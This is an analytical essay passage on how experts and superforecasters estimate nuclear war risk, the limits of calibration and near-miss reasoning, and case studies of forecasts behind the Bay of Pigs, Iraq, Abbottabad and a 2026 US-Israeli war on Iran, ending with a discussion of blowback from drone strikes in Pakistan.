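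The two groups agreed more about policies, where the researchers asked only how each policy would affect the risk. Among the experts, 89 percent thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk, as did 95 percent of the superforecasters. The median expert expected a reduction of 25 percent and the median superforecaster 15 percent. This fits the National Academies' advice to compare options instead of trying to determine the overall risk. These estimates are still only opinion, and some participants objected that states have left existing hotlines unanswered.

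### Whether a good record shows whom to trust

People who estimate the chance of nuclear war can also forecast events that researchers can check within a few years. If those who forecast these events most accurately also gave consistently lower odds of nuclear war, that would be a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. Its 172 questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4 percent among the superforecasters and 8 percent among the experts. Participants were unsure what base rate to use for such a rare event.

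Their answers may also have depended too little on the death toll specified in the question. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The superforecasters' 4 percent is roughly 0.05 percent a year, the same yearly chance that superforecasters gave in 2024 to an event killing 10 million. Both figures can be right only if the danger fell sharply between the two surveys or if nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people went on to kill hundreds of millions.

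By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule does well partly because most unlikely events don't happen in any given year, so it would be right about nuclear war every year until one began.

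Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so it gives no reason to prefer the 1 percent estimate to the 5 percent one. The superforecasters' caution about dramatic change can also make their forecasts less accurate. On four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, while the experts gave them 24.6 percent. The next set of questions will have answers in 2030.

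A much longer test used forecasts from 1988 and 1997. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other participants 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Expertise therefore improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no real difference to those about borders, and nobody can say which of the two subjects nuclear war resembles more.

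In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table also shows the constant yearly risk that each average answer implies.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Implied yearly risk | Other participants | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
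| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

No nuclear war happened in the first 25 years, so the specialists, who had given lower estimates, scored better than the others (0.01 compared with 0.06, where lower is better). A single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 and 100 years, so trusting the specialists over the others makes little difference to predictions for the decades ahead.

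The specialists' answers are more consistent, since they imply a fairly steady yearly risk. Researchers can check consistency without waiting for outcomes, but a forecaster could be perfectly consistent at 0.05 percent a year or at 5 percent. The study was also rough, because only 34 people took part in 1997 and they had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to round any estimate closer to zero than to 10 percent down to zero, which erases most of the range in dispute today.

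### Substitutes for ground truth

Some researchers score forecasters against other people's judgements instead of against events. Williams and colleagues asked every participant to predict the median expert's answers. The reasoning is that guessing what well-informed people will say requires thinking about what the evidence supports. Earlier research found that this kind of scoring can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. The method assumes that the expert panel's median is close to the truth. If the experts all make the same mistake, participants who predict that mistake will score higher than those who answer correctly.

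The method gave conflicting results in the 2024 study. The experts who were worst at predicting the panel's median for nuclear catastrophe put the risk at 25 percent, while the best third put it at 2 percent, which seems to favour low estimates. But the experts who were best at predicting the panel's answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher odds of catastrophe. The first result may also mean little, because people often assume that others think as they do. An expert who believes the risk is 25 percent will probably guess too high for the panel as well, in which case the score measures how typical someone's opinion is.

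Another approach is to break a war into steps and estimate the probability of each, though the result depends heavily on how the analyst divides things up. In a post with the forecasting researcher Josh Rosenberg, the nuclear policy expert Peter Scoblic tried estimating the odds of nuclear war to find out where he disagreed with a group of forecasters. In a later exchange, Scoblic and Rosenberg warned against listing the possible outcomes and treating them as equally likely. If the outcomes are "the war stays in Ukraine" and "the war spreads", each gets 50 percent. If the analyst instead lists four ways for the war to stay in Ukraine, the estimated chance that it spreads falls to 20 percent, even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

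The Carnegie Endowment used steps in three workshops in 2024, with 36 nuclear specialists, country specialists, skilled forecasters and other experts. They considered invented crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next:

1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
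3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. an adversary's nuclear strike on a US state

They could also add routes that skipped stages.

Small disagreements grow quickly when people multiply the probabilities of several steps. Giving each of the five steps a 10 percent chance produces an overall risk of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1 percent produces 1 in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the final stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Differences between the tiniest numbers probably mean nothing, because both people effectively mean "never". But the gap between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion is a real disagreement, and the participants' fields of expertise didn't explain who gave which answer.

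The workshops also offer a rare way to detect overconfidence without knowing any outcome. Participants stressed in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, yet their estimates implied that they were on average 70 to 75 percent sure which of sixteen routes a crisis would take if it ended in a strike on a US state. They named between five and eight different routes for each scenario. If 14 people each name one route and eight different routes are named, at most seven people can have chosen the same one, so no more than half could be right whatever route a real war took. If participants were as sure in a scenario with eight named routes as they were on average, they were overconfident.

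Part of this certainty may have come from the exercise itself. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that participants had to estimate only the chance of moving up one stage at a time, which may have biased them towards that route, and that some struggled with conditional probability. Its main advice is still sound. It recommends that leaders ask intelligence agencies for the range of individual estimates behind an agreed number. A president who hears "5 percent" should know whether the analysts all said about 5 percent or gave estimates ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent.

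Forecasters can also focus on earlier events, such as border clashes or troop movements, whose outcomes will soon be known. A forecasting group called Swift delivered forecasts of this kind on India and Pakistan and on Israel and Iran within 12 hours, according to ONN's summary of a webinar. Using such forecasts to judge the risk of nuclear war assumes that the early events make war more likely, but the median participant in the 2024 survey thought that many suggested warning signs, including a North Korean nuclear test, would make no difference. It also assumes that people who are good at forecasting clashes are good at judging what would follow, and the 2022 tournament has so far produced no evidence of this.

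### Near misses

The closest thing to a record of nuclear wars is the record of incidents that might have led to one. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that organisations with little experience of disaster can learn from near misses. But they noted that when two aircraft narrowly avoid a collision, the incident is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

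People seem to draw the comforting lesson from near misses. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but people rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the failed one. In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those told that earlier rovers had come through similar storms were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same estimate of the danger.

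Benoît Pelopidas similarly argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that officials and scholars have underrated how much luck helped avert disaster in past nuclear crises, and so are too confident that leaders can control the next one. Many of the participants who gave low estimates in 2024 instead thought that eighty years of crises without a nuclear attack showed that deterrence and safety mechanisms work.

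Which incidents people count as near misses may depend on their theories. In the 1997 study, Tetlock and colleagues found that those who thought deterrence was fragile saw many more close calls in the Cold War than those who thought it was robust (a correlation of 0.79), and also gave higher odds of a future war. Those who saw fewer close calls had better forecasting scores by 2022, but anyone who gave low odds was bound to score well because no war had happened.

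Even a nuclear explosion might not end disagreement about the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental detonation before 2030 would change people's estimates. About half of the experts would raise their estimate of a later catastrophe, but roughly 15 percent of participants would lower it, some because they thought the detonation would lead governments to make their weapons safer.

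If there had been ten serious incidents, each with an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through them all, so it is very unlikely that all ten were that dangerous. But if each had carried a 10 percent chance, the world would have had about a one in three chance of getting through them all, so ten escapes don't show that the safeguards are reliable. To estimate the risk more closely, historians have to find out whether a safeguard or something unplanned stopped each incident from getting worse.

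## Four decisions to use force: Cuba, Iraq, Abbottabad and Iran

Historians can study overconfidence by reconstructing what officials thought before they used force. They need to separate what advisers estimated, how they conveyed it, what the leader believed as a result, and what happened. Popular accounts often confuse these, so a bad outcome looks like proof of a bad forecast.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

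The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success, but their report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, had expected readers to take the phrase as "not too good", according to Friedman and colleagues, who draw on Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion. Gray came to believe that his wording had made the blunder possible, and it still troubled him in 1977. Kennedy resented the chiefs for not expressing their doubts more clearly.

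The estimate was also for a different plan. In early February 1961 the chiefs assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the exiles could hide if the invasion failed. Kennedy thought this too conspicuous, and in March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which had swamps behind the beaches. The chiefs considered the new site the best alternative but still preferred Trinidad. The operation Kennedy approved therefore probably had less than a 30 percent chance of success. About 1,400 exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

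Kennedy might have approved the invasion even if his advisers had given him a clear numerical estimate of the odds. A leader can reasonably accept a 30 percent chance of success if failure would do little harm, and Kennedy apparently thought that the exiles could still escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That was hardly possible from the Bay of Pigs. His mistake about the consequences of failure may have mattered as much as his mistake about the odds.

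The defeat doesn't show that the chiefs' estimate was right, either, because it is only one outcome.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

American intelligence on Iraq's weapons was wrong, and its wording hid how uncertain it was. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 used the phrase "we assess" for the claim that Iraq was making mustard gas and sarin again, and "we judge" for the claim that its biological weapons programme was active. Friedman and colleagues point out that readers can infer little more from such verbs than that the analysts think a statement is probably true.

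The estimate did record a dispute over the aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Little of this doubt appeared in what leaders told the public. Vice-President Dick Cheney had said in August, before the estimate was written, that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

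In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that the analysts should have been much less certain, but that the evidence still made weapons the more plausible conclusion. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had obstructed inspectors for years. If Jervis is right, even a well-calibrated analyst would have judged weapons more likely than not, and been mistaken. An analyst who said 65 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.90 for one who said 95 percent (lower is better).

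It is unclear whether an estimate of 65 percent would have prevented the war. The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), attributes President George W. Bush's decision to fear of another attack after September 11, confidence in American power, and hubris. Frightened leaders may act on very small probabilities. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Under a rule like that, calibration hardly matters, because estimates of 5 and 95 percent lead to the same action.

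The occupation was a different kind of failure, because officials had a fairly accurate forecast and gave it little weight. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council warned that Iraq was a deeply divided society whose factions might well fight one another unless an occupying force stopped them. In February the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, publicly dismissed that figure. The administration had started planning the invasion in November 2001, but it didn't set up its main office for postwar Iraq until January 2003, two months before the troops went in.

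The political scientist Aaron Rapport offers a psychological explanation in *Waging War, Planning Peace* (2015). People tend to judge near events by how feasible they are and distant ones by how desirable they are. Since an occupation comes after the fighting, leaders think about what they hope it will achieve and neglect how hard it will be. This would explain how the same officials could plan an invasion in detail but barely plan the occupation.

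Politics could also explain the neglect, because a frank estimate of the cost of the occupation would have made it harder to win support for the war. Both explanations predict the same neglect, so the Iraq case alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Abbottabad, 2011

Unlike Kennedy, President Obama received plenty of numerical estimates, but they varied widely. The CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, but nobody had seen Osama bin Laden's face there. In spring 2011 analysts and officials put the chance that he was inside at between 30 or 40 percent and 95 percent. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 percent. Morell told Obama that everyone had the same evidence and that the estimates differed because of people's experience. Analysts who had spent recent years foiling terrorist plots were more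 confident than those who had lived through the mistake over Iraq's weapons.

Obama found the range of numbers confusing and told his advisers that the odds were about 50-50. He ordered the raid anyway, and American commandos killed bin Laden in the compound in the early hours of 2 May.

Friedman and Zeckhauser analysed the debate in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) and argued that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single number without losing anything that matters to an immediate decision. Suppose a president gives equal weight to an analyst who says 40 percent and another who says 90. The chance that bin Laden is in Abbottabad is then the average, 65 percent, and the president should act exactly as if everyone had said 65. Most of the estimates Obama heard were above 50 percent, so he was probably discarding information when he called the odds even.

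The spread still matters if the president can wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts express confidence by saying how far new information might shift their estimate. If another month of surveillance could move an estimate of 65 percent to 20 or 95 percent, waiting may be worthwhile. If new intelligence could move it only a few points, the president gains little from waiting, and the target may leave.

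Bin Laden's presence in the Abbottabad compound doesn't show which analyst was best calibrated. The table gives the Brier score for several estimates, and the score each would have received if the commandos had found someone else.

| Estimate that bin Laden was there | Score if he was there | Score if he wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
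| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |

The analysts who were most confident that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound proved the most accurate, but they would have been the least accurate if he had not been there. Someone who had thought the 95 percent and 60 percent estimates equally credible should, after learning that he was there, have been only 61 percent sure that the 95 percent estimate was the better one.

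### Judging a decision by its result

If Obama's own estimate was right, half of all such raids would break into the home of someone other than bin Laden, in a country that was officially an ally, and people would remember the decision as reckless. One of the helicopters crash-landed in the compound, and a harder landing could have led people to the same judgement. A 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, which failed after helicopters broke down and in which eight servicemen died, is still remembered as a fiasco.

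Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with descriptions of medical decisions, such as whether to operate on a heart patient. Participants rated the same decision worse when the patient died, even though they knew the odds the doctor had faced. People showed the same bias when they rated Dillon and Tinsley's lucky space manager almost as highly as a successful one.

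Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four endings had been. He first told some of them that one of the four had happened. Whichever ending they were given, they rated it as more likely than other participants did and found reasons for it in the account.

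Both biases affect how people now judge the war with Iran, because most accounts of the decision appeared after the war had begun to go badly.

### Iran, 2026: what the president heard

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fullest account of President Trump's decision is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times reconstruction based on anonymous interviews. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told Trump and his advisers in the White House that conditions pointed to almost certain victory. American analysts checked his claims overnight and concluded that the first two of the plan's four parts, killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, were achievable. They thought the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular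 government, were unrealistic. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical".

Other warnings came from the president's most senior advisers. According to a Wall Street Journal report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Trump in several briefings that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade normally passes through the strait. According to Ynetnews's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, warned that Iran would probably close the strait and attack American forces, and that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power.

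| Question | Netanyahu's presentation | American officials | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attack cripple Iran's missile forces? | Yes, in a few weeks | Achievable | Iran reportedly still had about 70% of its missiles in May |
| Will Iran close the strait? | It will be too weak | A serious risk (Caine), likely (Gabbard) | Iran took control of it within days |
| Will Iran hit American interests in nearby countries? | Minimal chance | Likely (Gabbard) | Iran attacked all six Gulf states on the first day |
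| Will Iranians overthrow the government? | Bombing could help them do so | Unrealistic | The government was still in control in August |
| Who will replace Khamenei? | Possibly a secular leader | Possibly hard-liners (CIA) | His hard-line son, Mojtaba |

The American officials were right more often than Netanyahu, but they seem to have been too optimistic about the missiles. The 70 percent figure came from an unnamed official in *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*, a Washington Post report that the Philadelphia Inquirer ran in May. Trump said that week that 18 or 19 percent of the missiles were left. By then Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites.

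Outside experts also made assumptions that failed, which Ewers and Tabatabai list in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*. Experts had expected Iran's allied militias to do much more of the fighting, and Iran to spare Gulf countries that stayed out of the war, Oman in particular, and to close the strait only as a last resort. Listing only the warnings that came true therefore makes the experts look more accurate than they were.

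Trump knew about the risk to the strait. According to To Vima, he told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing it, and that the military could handle the problem if it didn't. Two beliefs like these can combine to make a danger seem very unlikely. If a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy will close a strait, and a 20 percent chance that the navy will then be unable to reopen it quickly, the leader's estimate of the chance of a long closure should be 4 percent. If both chances are really 70 percent, the actual chance is 49 percent.

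Trump also told his advisers that regime change would be "their problem" and that his decision didn't depend on it. But his expectation about the strait depended on Iran's leaders giving way quickly. A government can surrender without collapsing, but one strong enough to survive the bombing could also choose to fight on.

The way Caine conveyed his warnings may have weakened them. He thought his job was to present options and risks, and he never told Trump the war was a bad idea. According to The Irish Times, some listeners felt he was arguing every side at once. He might describe the difficulty of one part of the operation, then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs, and Trump seemed to think the second point cancelled the first. The Nightly's *All the President’s men* reports that Caine warned of significant American casualties, and that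 days later Trump publicly described his advice as far more reassuring. Trump may have misunderstood him, as Kennedy misunderstood "a fair chance", or may have chosen to present the advice differently. None of these accounts mentions anyone giving Trump a probability that Iran would close the strait.

### Did the planners foresee the closure?

Some reports suggest that the planners themselves underestimated the danger. In *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues reported for CNN that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had misjudged Iran's willingness to close the strait. Three sources said that senior officials had admitted to lawmakers, in classified briefings, that they hadn't planned for Iran to close it in response to the strikes. The officials had believed that a closure would hurt Iran more than the United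 States. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the report "patently ridiculous", and the White House said that it had prepared for anything Iran might do.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can have a plan for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and still not expect to need it. The American military has had such plans for decades. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump*, a New York Times report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes former officials who say Iran closed the strait in every war game they took part in on a major American attack.

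The war games also seem to have been wrong about how Iran would close the strait. Planners assumed that Iran would lay so many mines that its own tankers couldn't get through either, which is why Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called closing the strait "economic suicide" in 2025. Instead, Iran relied mainly on drones and missiles launched from the shore, which let it attack other countries' ships while its own kept sailing for weeks. The officials who thought that Iran wouldn't harm its own exports were reasoning sensibly from a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned of this problem: an estimate that a risk is small is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

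The government's actions before the attack are better evidence of what it expected than officials' later statements, because nobody can revise those actions. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that an administration expecting wide retaliation would probably have sent more air defences to the Gulf and made Iran's small attack boats a higher priority. The State Department also didn't urge Americans to leave countries in the region until the war had started. There may have been other reasons for these choices, since interceptors were already scarce and an evacuation might have warned Iran that an attack was coming. Still, the evidence fits a government that thought a large Iranian response was possible but unlikely.

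### A run of easy successes

On 3 January 2026 American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. The Irish Times reports that the raid increased Trump's confidence in the military, and that Iran's weak response to the American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 had already given him the impression that a war with Iran would be quick. Trump replied "Because it always is" when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him, a couple of weeks before the attack, how he knew that things would be all right.

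RUSI's commentary states outright that the Maduro raid inflated Trump's expectations. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes mostly from aides' impressions. Trump had long favoured a hard line on Iran and might have ordered the attack even without the raid. Ewers and Tabatabai say only that he may have expected a repeat of June 2025 or of the muted response after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

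A leader who has often heard dire warnings that came to nothing has some reason to discount the next one, but past successes were weak evidence about whether Iran would close the strait. Iran left it open after both the 2020 killing and the 2025 bombing. Two cases without a closure are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of closure as high as 78 percent each time.

The raid in Venezuela and the earlier strikes on Iran were also poor comparisons. The raid removed one man and left most of his government in place, and the strikes had limited aims. In 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader and called for the fall of its government. Dennis Ross, a former White House official, told The New York Times that Iran had backed down over the strait after an American warning in 2011 because it wouldn't risk its leaders' survival. Once those leaders were fighting for survival,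 they had much less reason to hold back.

### The administration's case, and the war in December

The administration says Trump understood the risks and acted to remove a greater one. Netanyahu had told him that waiting would be more dangerous, because Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors, and might soon be able to protect its nuclear programme from attack. In the last talks before the war, Iran turned down an American offer of free nuclear fuel. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the attack was itself "intended to deprive them of their ability to close the Strait". Officials also point to the destruction of much of Iran's navy and arms industry, and say the disruption to energy supplies is temporary.

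Nobody will know what Iran would have done with its missiles and nuclear programme if the United States had not attacked, so the claim that waiting was riskier than attacking may be right even though the war has gone badly. The administration's forecast of how long the war would last is easier to check. Axios' *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* quotes Leavitt as saying in March that Trump and the Pentagon had predicted four to six weeks.

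After a ceasefire in April, Trump imposed a naval blockade, expecting it to make Iran accept his terms. The CIA estimated in May that Iran could hold out for at least three to four months before facing more severe hardship. That forecast was never properly tested, because the United States lifted the blockade on 18 June under an interim agreement and restored it on 14 July when the deal broke down, according to Iran International. By late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, Ynetnews reports. Hegseth estimated the cost at $37.5 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

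The war was still unresolved in early December. On 1 December Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Yang, 2026, *Trump says US no longer seeking agreement with Iran*). *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Gulf crude exports had almost fully recovered in October, partly because American forces were protecting a shipping lane near Oman. In November they fell back to about 80 percent of their prewar level, partly because Iran was stepping up its attacks. By then 26 seafarers had died since the war began. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that two more tankers had hit mines on the night of 1 December (Reuters, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*).

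Each government seems to think it can outlast the other. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) described each side in November as acting as if time favoured it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that by May both sincerely believed they had won. This looks like the mutual optimism Blainey described, although each side could also be bluffing to get better terms.

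### Missing forecasts and forecasts given little weight

A leader may be surprised because nobody made the right forecast, or because someone did and the leader gave it little weight. Better spies and analysis can help with the first problem but not the second.

| Case | Forecast that leaders lacked | Forecast that leaders had but gave little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1961 | Clear odds for the plan that Kennedy approved | The chiefs' preference for the first landing site |
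| Iraq, 2002–03 | A calibrated estimate of Iraq's weapons | Warnings about the occupation |
| Iran, 2026 | That Iran could close the strait and keep exporting | That Iran might close the strait at all |

Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, argued in the 1970s that surprises often arise after the analysis is done, when leaders decide what to do with it. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* applies his argument to Iran. It proposes the term "permission capture" for a process in which sound intelligence has less influence because the president prefers advisers who make action seem easy.

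Just Security also considers a more forgiving reading, that Trump made a defensible judgement from contested evidence and turned out to be wrong. It rejects this because most senior officials had bluntly dismissed regime change. That argument is good on regime change but weaker on the strait, where many of the same officials seem to have shared Trump's optimism. According to Ynetnews, Hegseth and Caine told him several times that they would deal with any problems that arose.

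A leader may have sound reasons for giving a forecast little weight. They may think the event is less likely or less harmful than the adviser believes, or that the alternative is worse. Only the judgement about likelihood is a question of calibration. Trump seems to have relied on all three reasons, so even a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance of closure might not have changed his mind.

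How a government is organised affects which forecasts reach its leader. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that leaders get better information when agencies can take part in decisions and challenge one another. But such agencies can also do a leader more political harm, so many leaders limit their role and miscalculate more often.

Trump kept the planning group small to prevent leaks and to act quickly. The Irish Times reports that he left out the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the oil crisis. Three weeks into the war, Treverton wrote in *How the National Security Council typically functions* that the intelligence agencies seemed to have had little part in the decision. Treasury and energy experts might have asked whether Iran could close the strait to others while still selling its own oil. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent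 that kind of challenge. The Abbottabad raid was also planned in great secrecy, but the White House still had a separate team of analysts look for flaws in the case that bin Laden was there.

### How far to trust the accounts

Much of what the public knows about the Iran decision comes from anonymous sources with reputations to protect. Accounts of Vice-President JD Vance's role, for example, differ in emphasis. The Irish Times describes him as the strongest opponent of the war in the inner circle. The Nightly reports that few in that circle objected, and that even Vance argued for going "big" and "fast" if the United States was going to attack. Both can be true, since he may have opposed the war and then wanted it over quickly, but each account alone gives a very different idea of the debate.

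Reporters also disagree about who took part. Cohen and colleagues describe the treasury and energy secretaries as key players throughout the planning of the war, while The Irish Times says they were excluded from the group that planned it. Once a war goes badly, officials who gave both warnings and reassurances have good reason to tell reporters about the warnings.

The older cases are better documented but have similar problems. Gray's explanation of "a fair chance" comes from a book published 18 years after the invasion, and he had reason to blame the wording rather than the advice. Leffler interviewed many of Bush's former officials, who care how they are remembered.

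All four decisions are also famous because of how they turned out. Leaders have presumably overruled many warnings without suffering for it, and historians rarely study those occasions. As Lerch and colleagues' simulation showed, looking only at disasters makes people who always predict them seem like better forecasters than they are. These cases can show how a forecast gets lost or distorted on its way to a decision, but not how often that happens.

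Just Security recommends that Congress obtain a record of what the intelligence agencies assessed before each use of force, including their dissents, the gaps in their evidence and the assumptions behind the plan. If the agencies also recorded probabilities, and the records covered operations that went smoothly as well as those that didn't, researchers could score the warnings without relying on anyone's memory.

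## Blowback in past interventions, and deciding when it is uncertain

Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz within days of the attack in 2026, so people soon knew which warnings about the strait had been right. Other harms from an intervention can take decades to appear, and by then people disagree about what caused them. Leaders still have to weigh these harms before they act. Researchers have studied how often they followed earlier interventions, and have proposed several ways to decide when nobody knows how likely they are.

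### From CIA jargon to common use

The word "blowback" originated in the CIA, which first used it in March 1954 in a report on the 1953 operation that overthrew Mohammed Mossadegh's government in Iran, according to an October 2001 article in The Nation by the political scientist Chalmers Johnson. Johnson had made the word famous with a book published in 2000. History News Network's *Chalmers Johnson's "Blowback" for the 21st Century* quotes his definition of it as the unintended consequences of policies "kept secret from the American people". The secrecy mattered to him because people who don't know what their government has done will see retaliation as unprovoked.

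Johnson also used "blowback" more loosely. The Nation's *Manifest Duplicity*, a review of the book, notes that he applied the word to the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103. He saw that attack as retaliation for an American air raid on Libya, which had not been secret. Today the word usually means any unintended harm a state later suffers from its own actions.

The definition of blowback affects what researchers find. After American drone strikes in Pakistan, Taliban gunmen killed hundreds of tribal elders and their relatives, some of whom they suspected of spying for the CIA. Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, counts these killings as blowback because they were an unintended consequence of a covert programme. Butt thinks one well-known study treats blowback as a net increase in the number of anti-American terrorists, which would exclude the killings.

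### Why blowback is hard to measure

The coup in Iran contributed to the anger behind the revolution of 1979, after which Iranian students held 52 Americans hostage for more than a year. But the revolution came 26 years after the coup, and the shah's repression and the clergy's opposition also helped cause it. The CIA didn't publicly acknowledge its part in the coup until 2013. Nobody knows how Iran would have treated the United States if Mossadegh had stayed in power.

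Blowback can take years to appear, so it is easy to conclude too early that an action did no harm. Butt argues that researchers can't tell how many militants a policy has created by counting attacks at the time. In the 1980s the CIA supported Afghan and other fighters against the Soviet Union, and he thinks the blowback became visible only in 2001.

People can disagree about what caused an attack even when the attacker explains his motives. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York in 2010, told the court that he was retaliating for drone strikes, but he also named the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. One scholar concluded that he would probably have become a terrorist even without drones. Butt replies that such a strict standard would rule out almost any evidence of blowback.

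Blowback may also be too rare to detect. Suppose a campaign of strikes raises the yearly chance of a major attack on the country conducting it from 1 to 2 percent. The chance of at least one attack in 20 years then rises from 18 to 33 percent, which leaves a two-in-three chance that no attack will happen and the campaign will look harmless.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The United States has carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, nearly all of them in what were then the Federally Administered Tribal Areas (FATA), a region on the Afghan border. With so many strikes, researchers can look for patterns instead of arguing about single cases. But they can't just compare violence before and after the campaign, because the United States may strike more when it expects more violence. Militant attacks in FATA were already rising before the strikes became frequent in 2008.

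Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), compared FATA's seven districts week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected all of them in the same week, such as a religious festival. They argue that the exact week of a strike is close to random, because clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's work schedule can delay it. The districts had 0.88 militant attacks a week on average, compared with 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. They found no clear sign that militants had moved their attacks to neighbouring areas.

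They looked for effects up to five weeks after a strike but got inconsistent results, and they make no claim about the long run.

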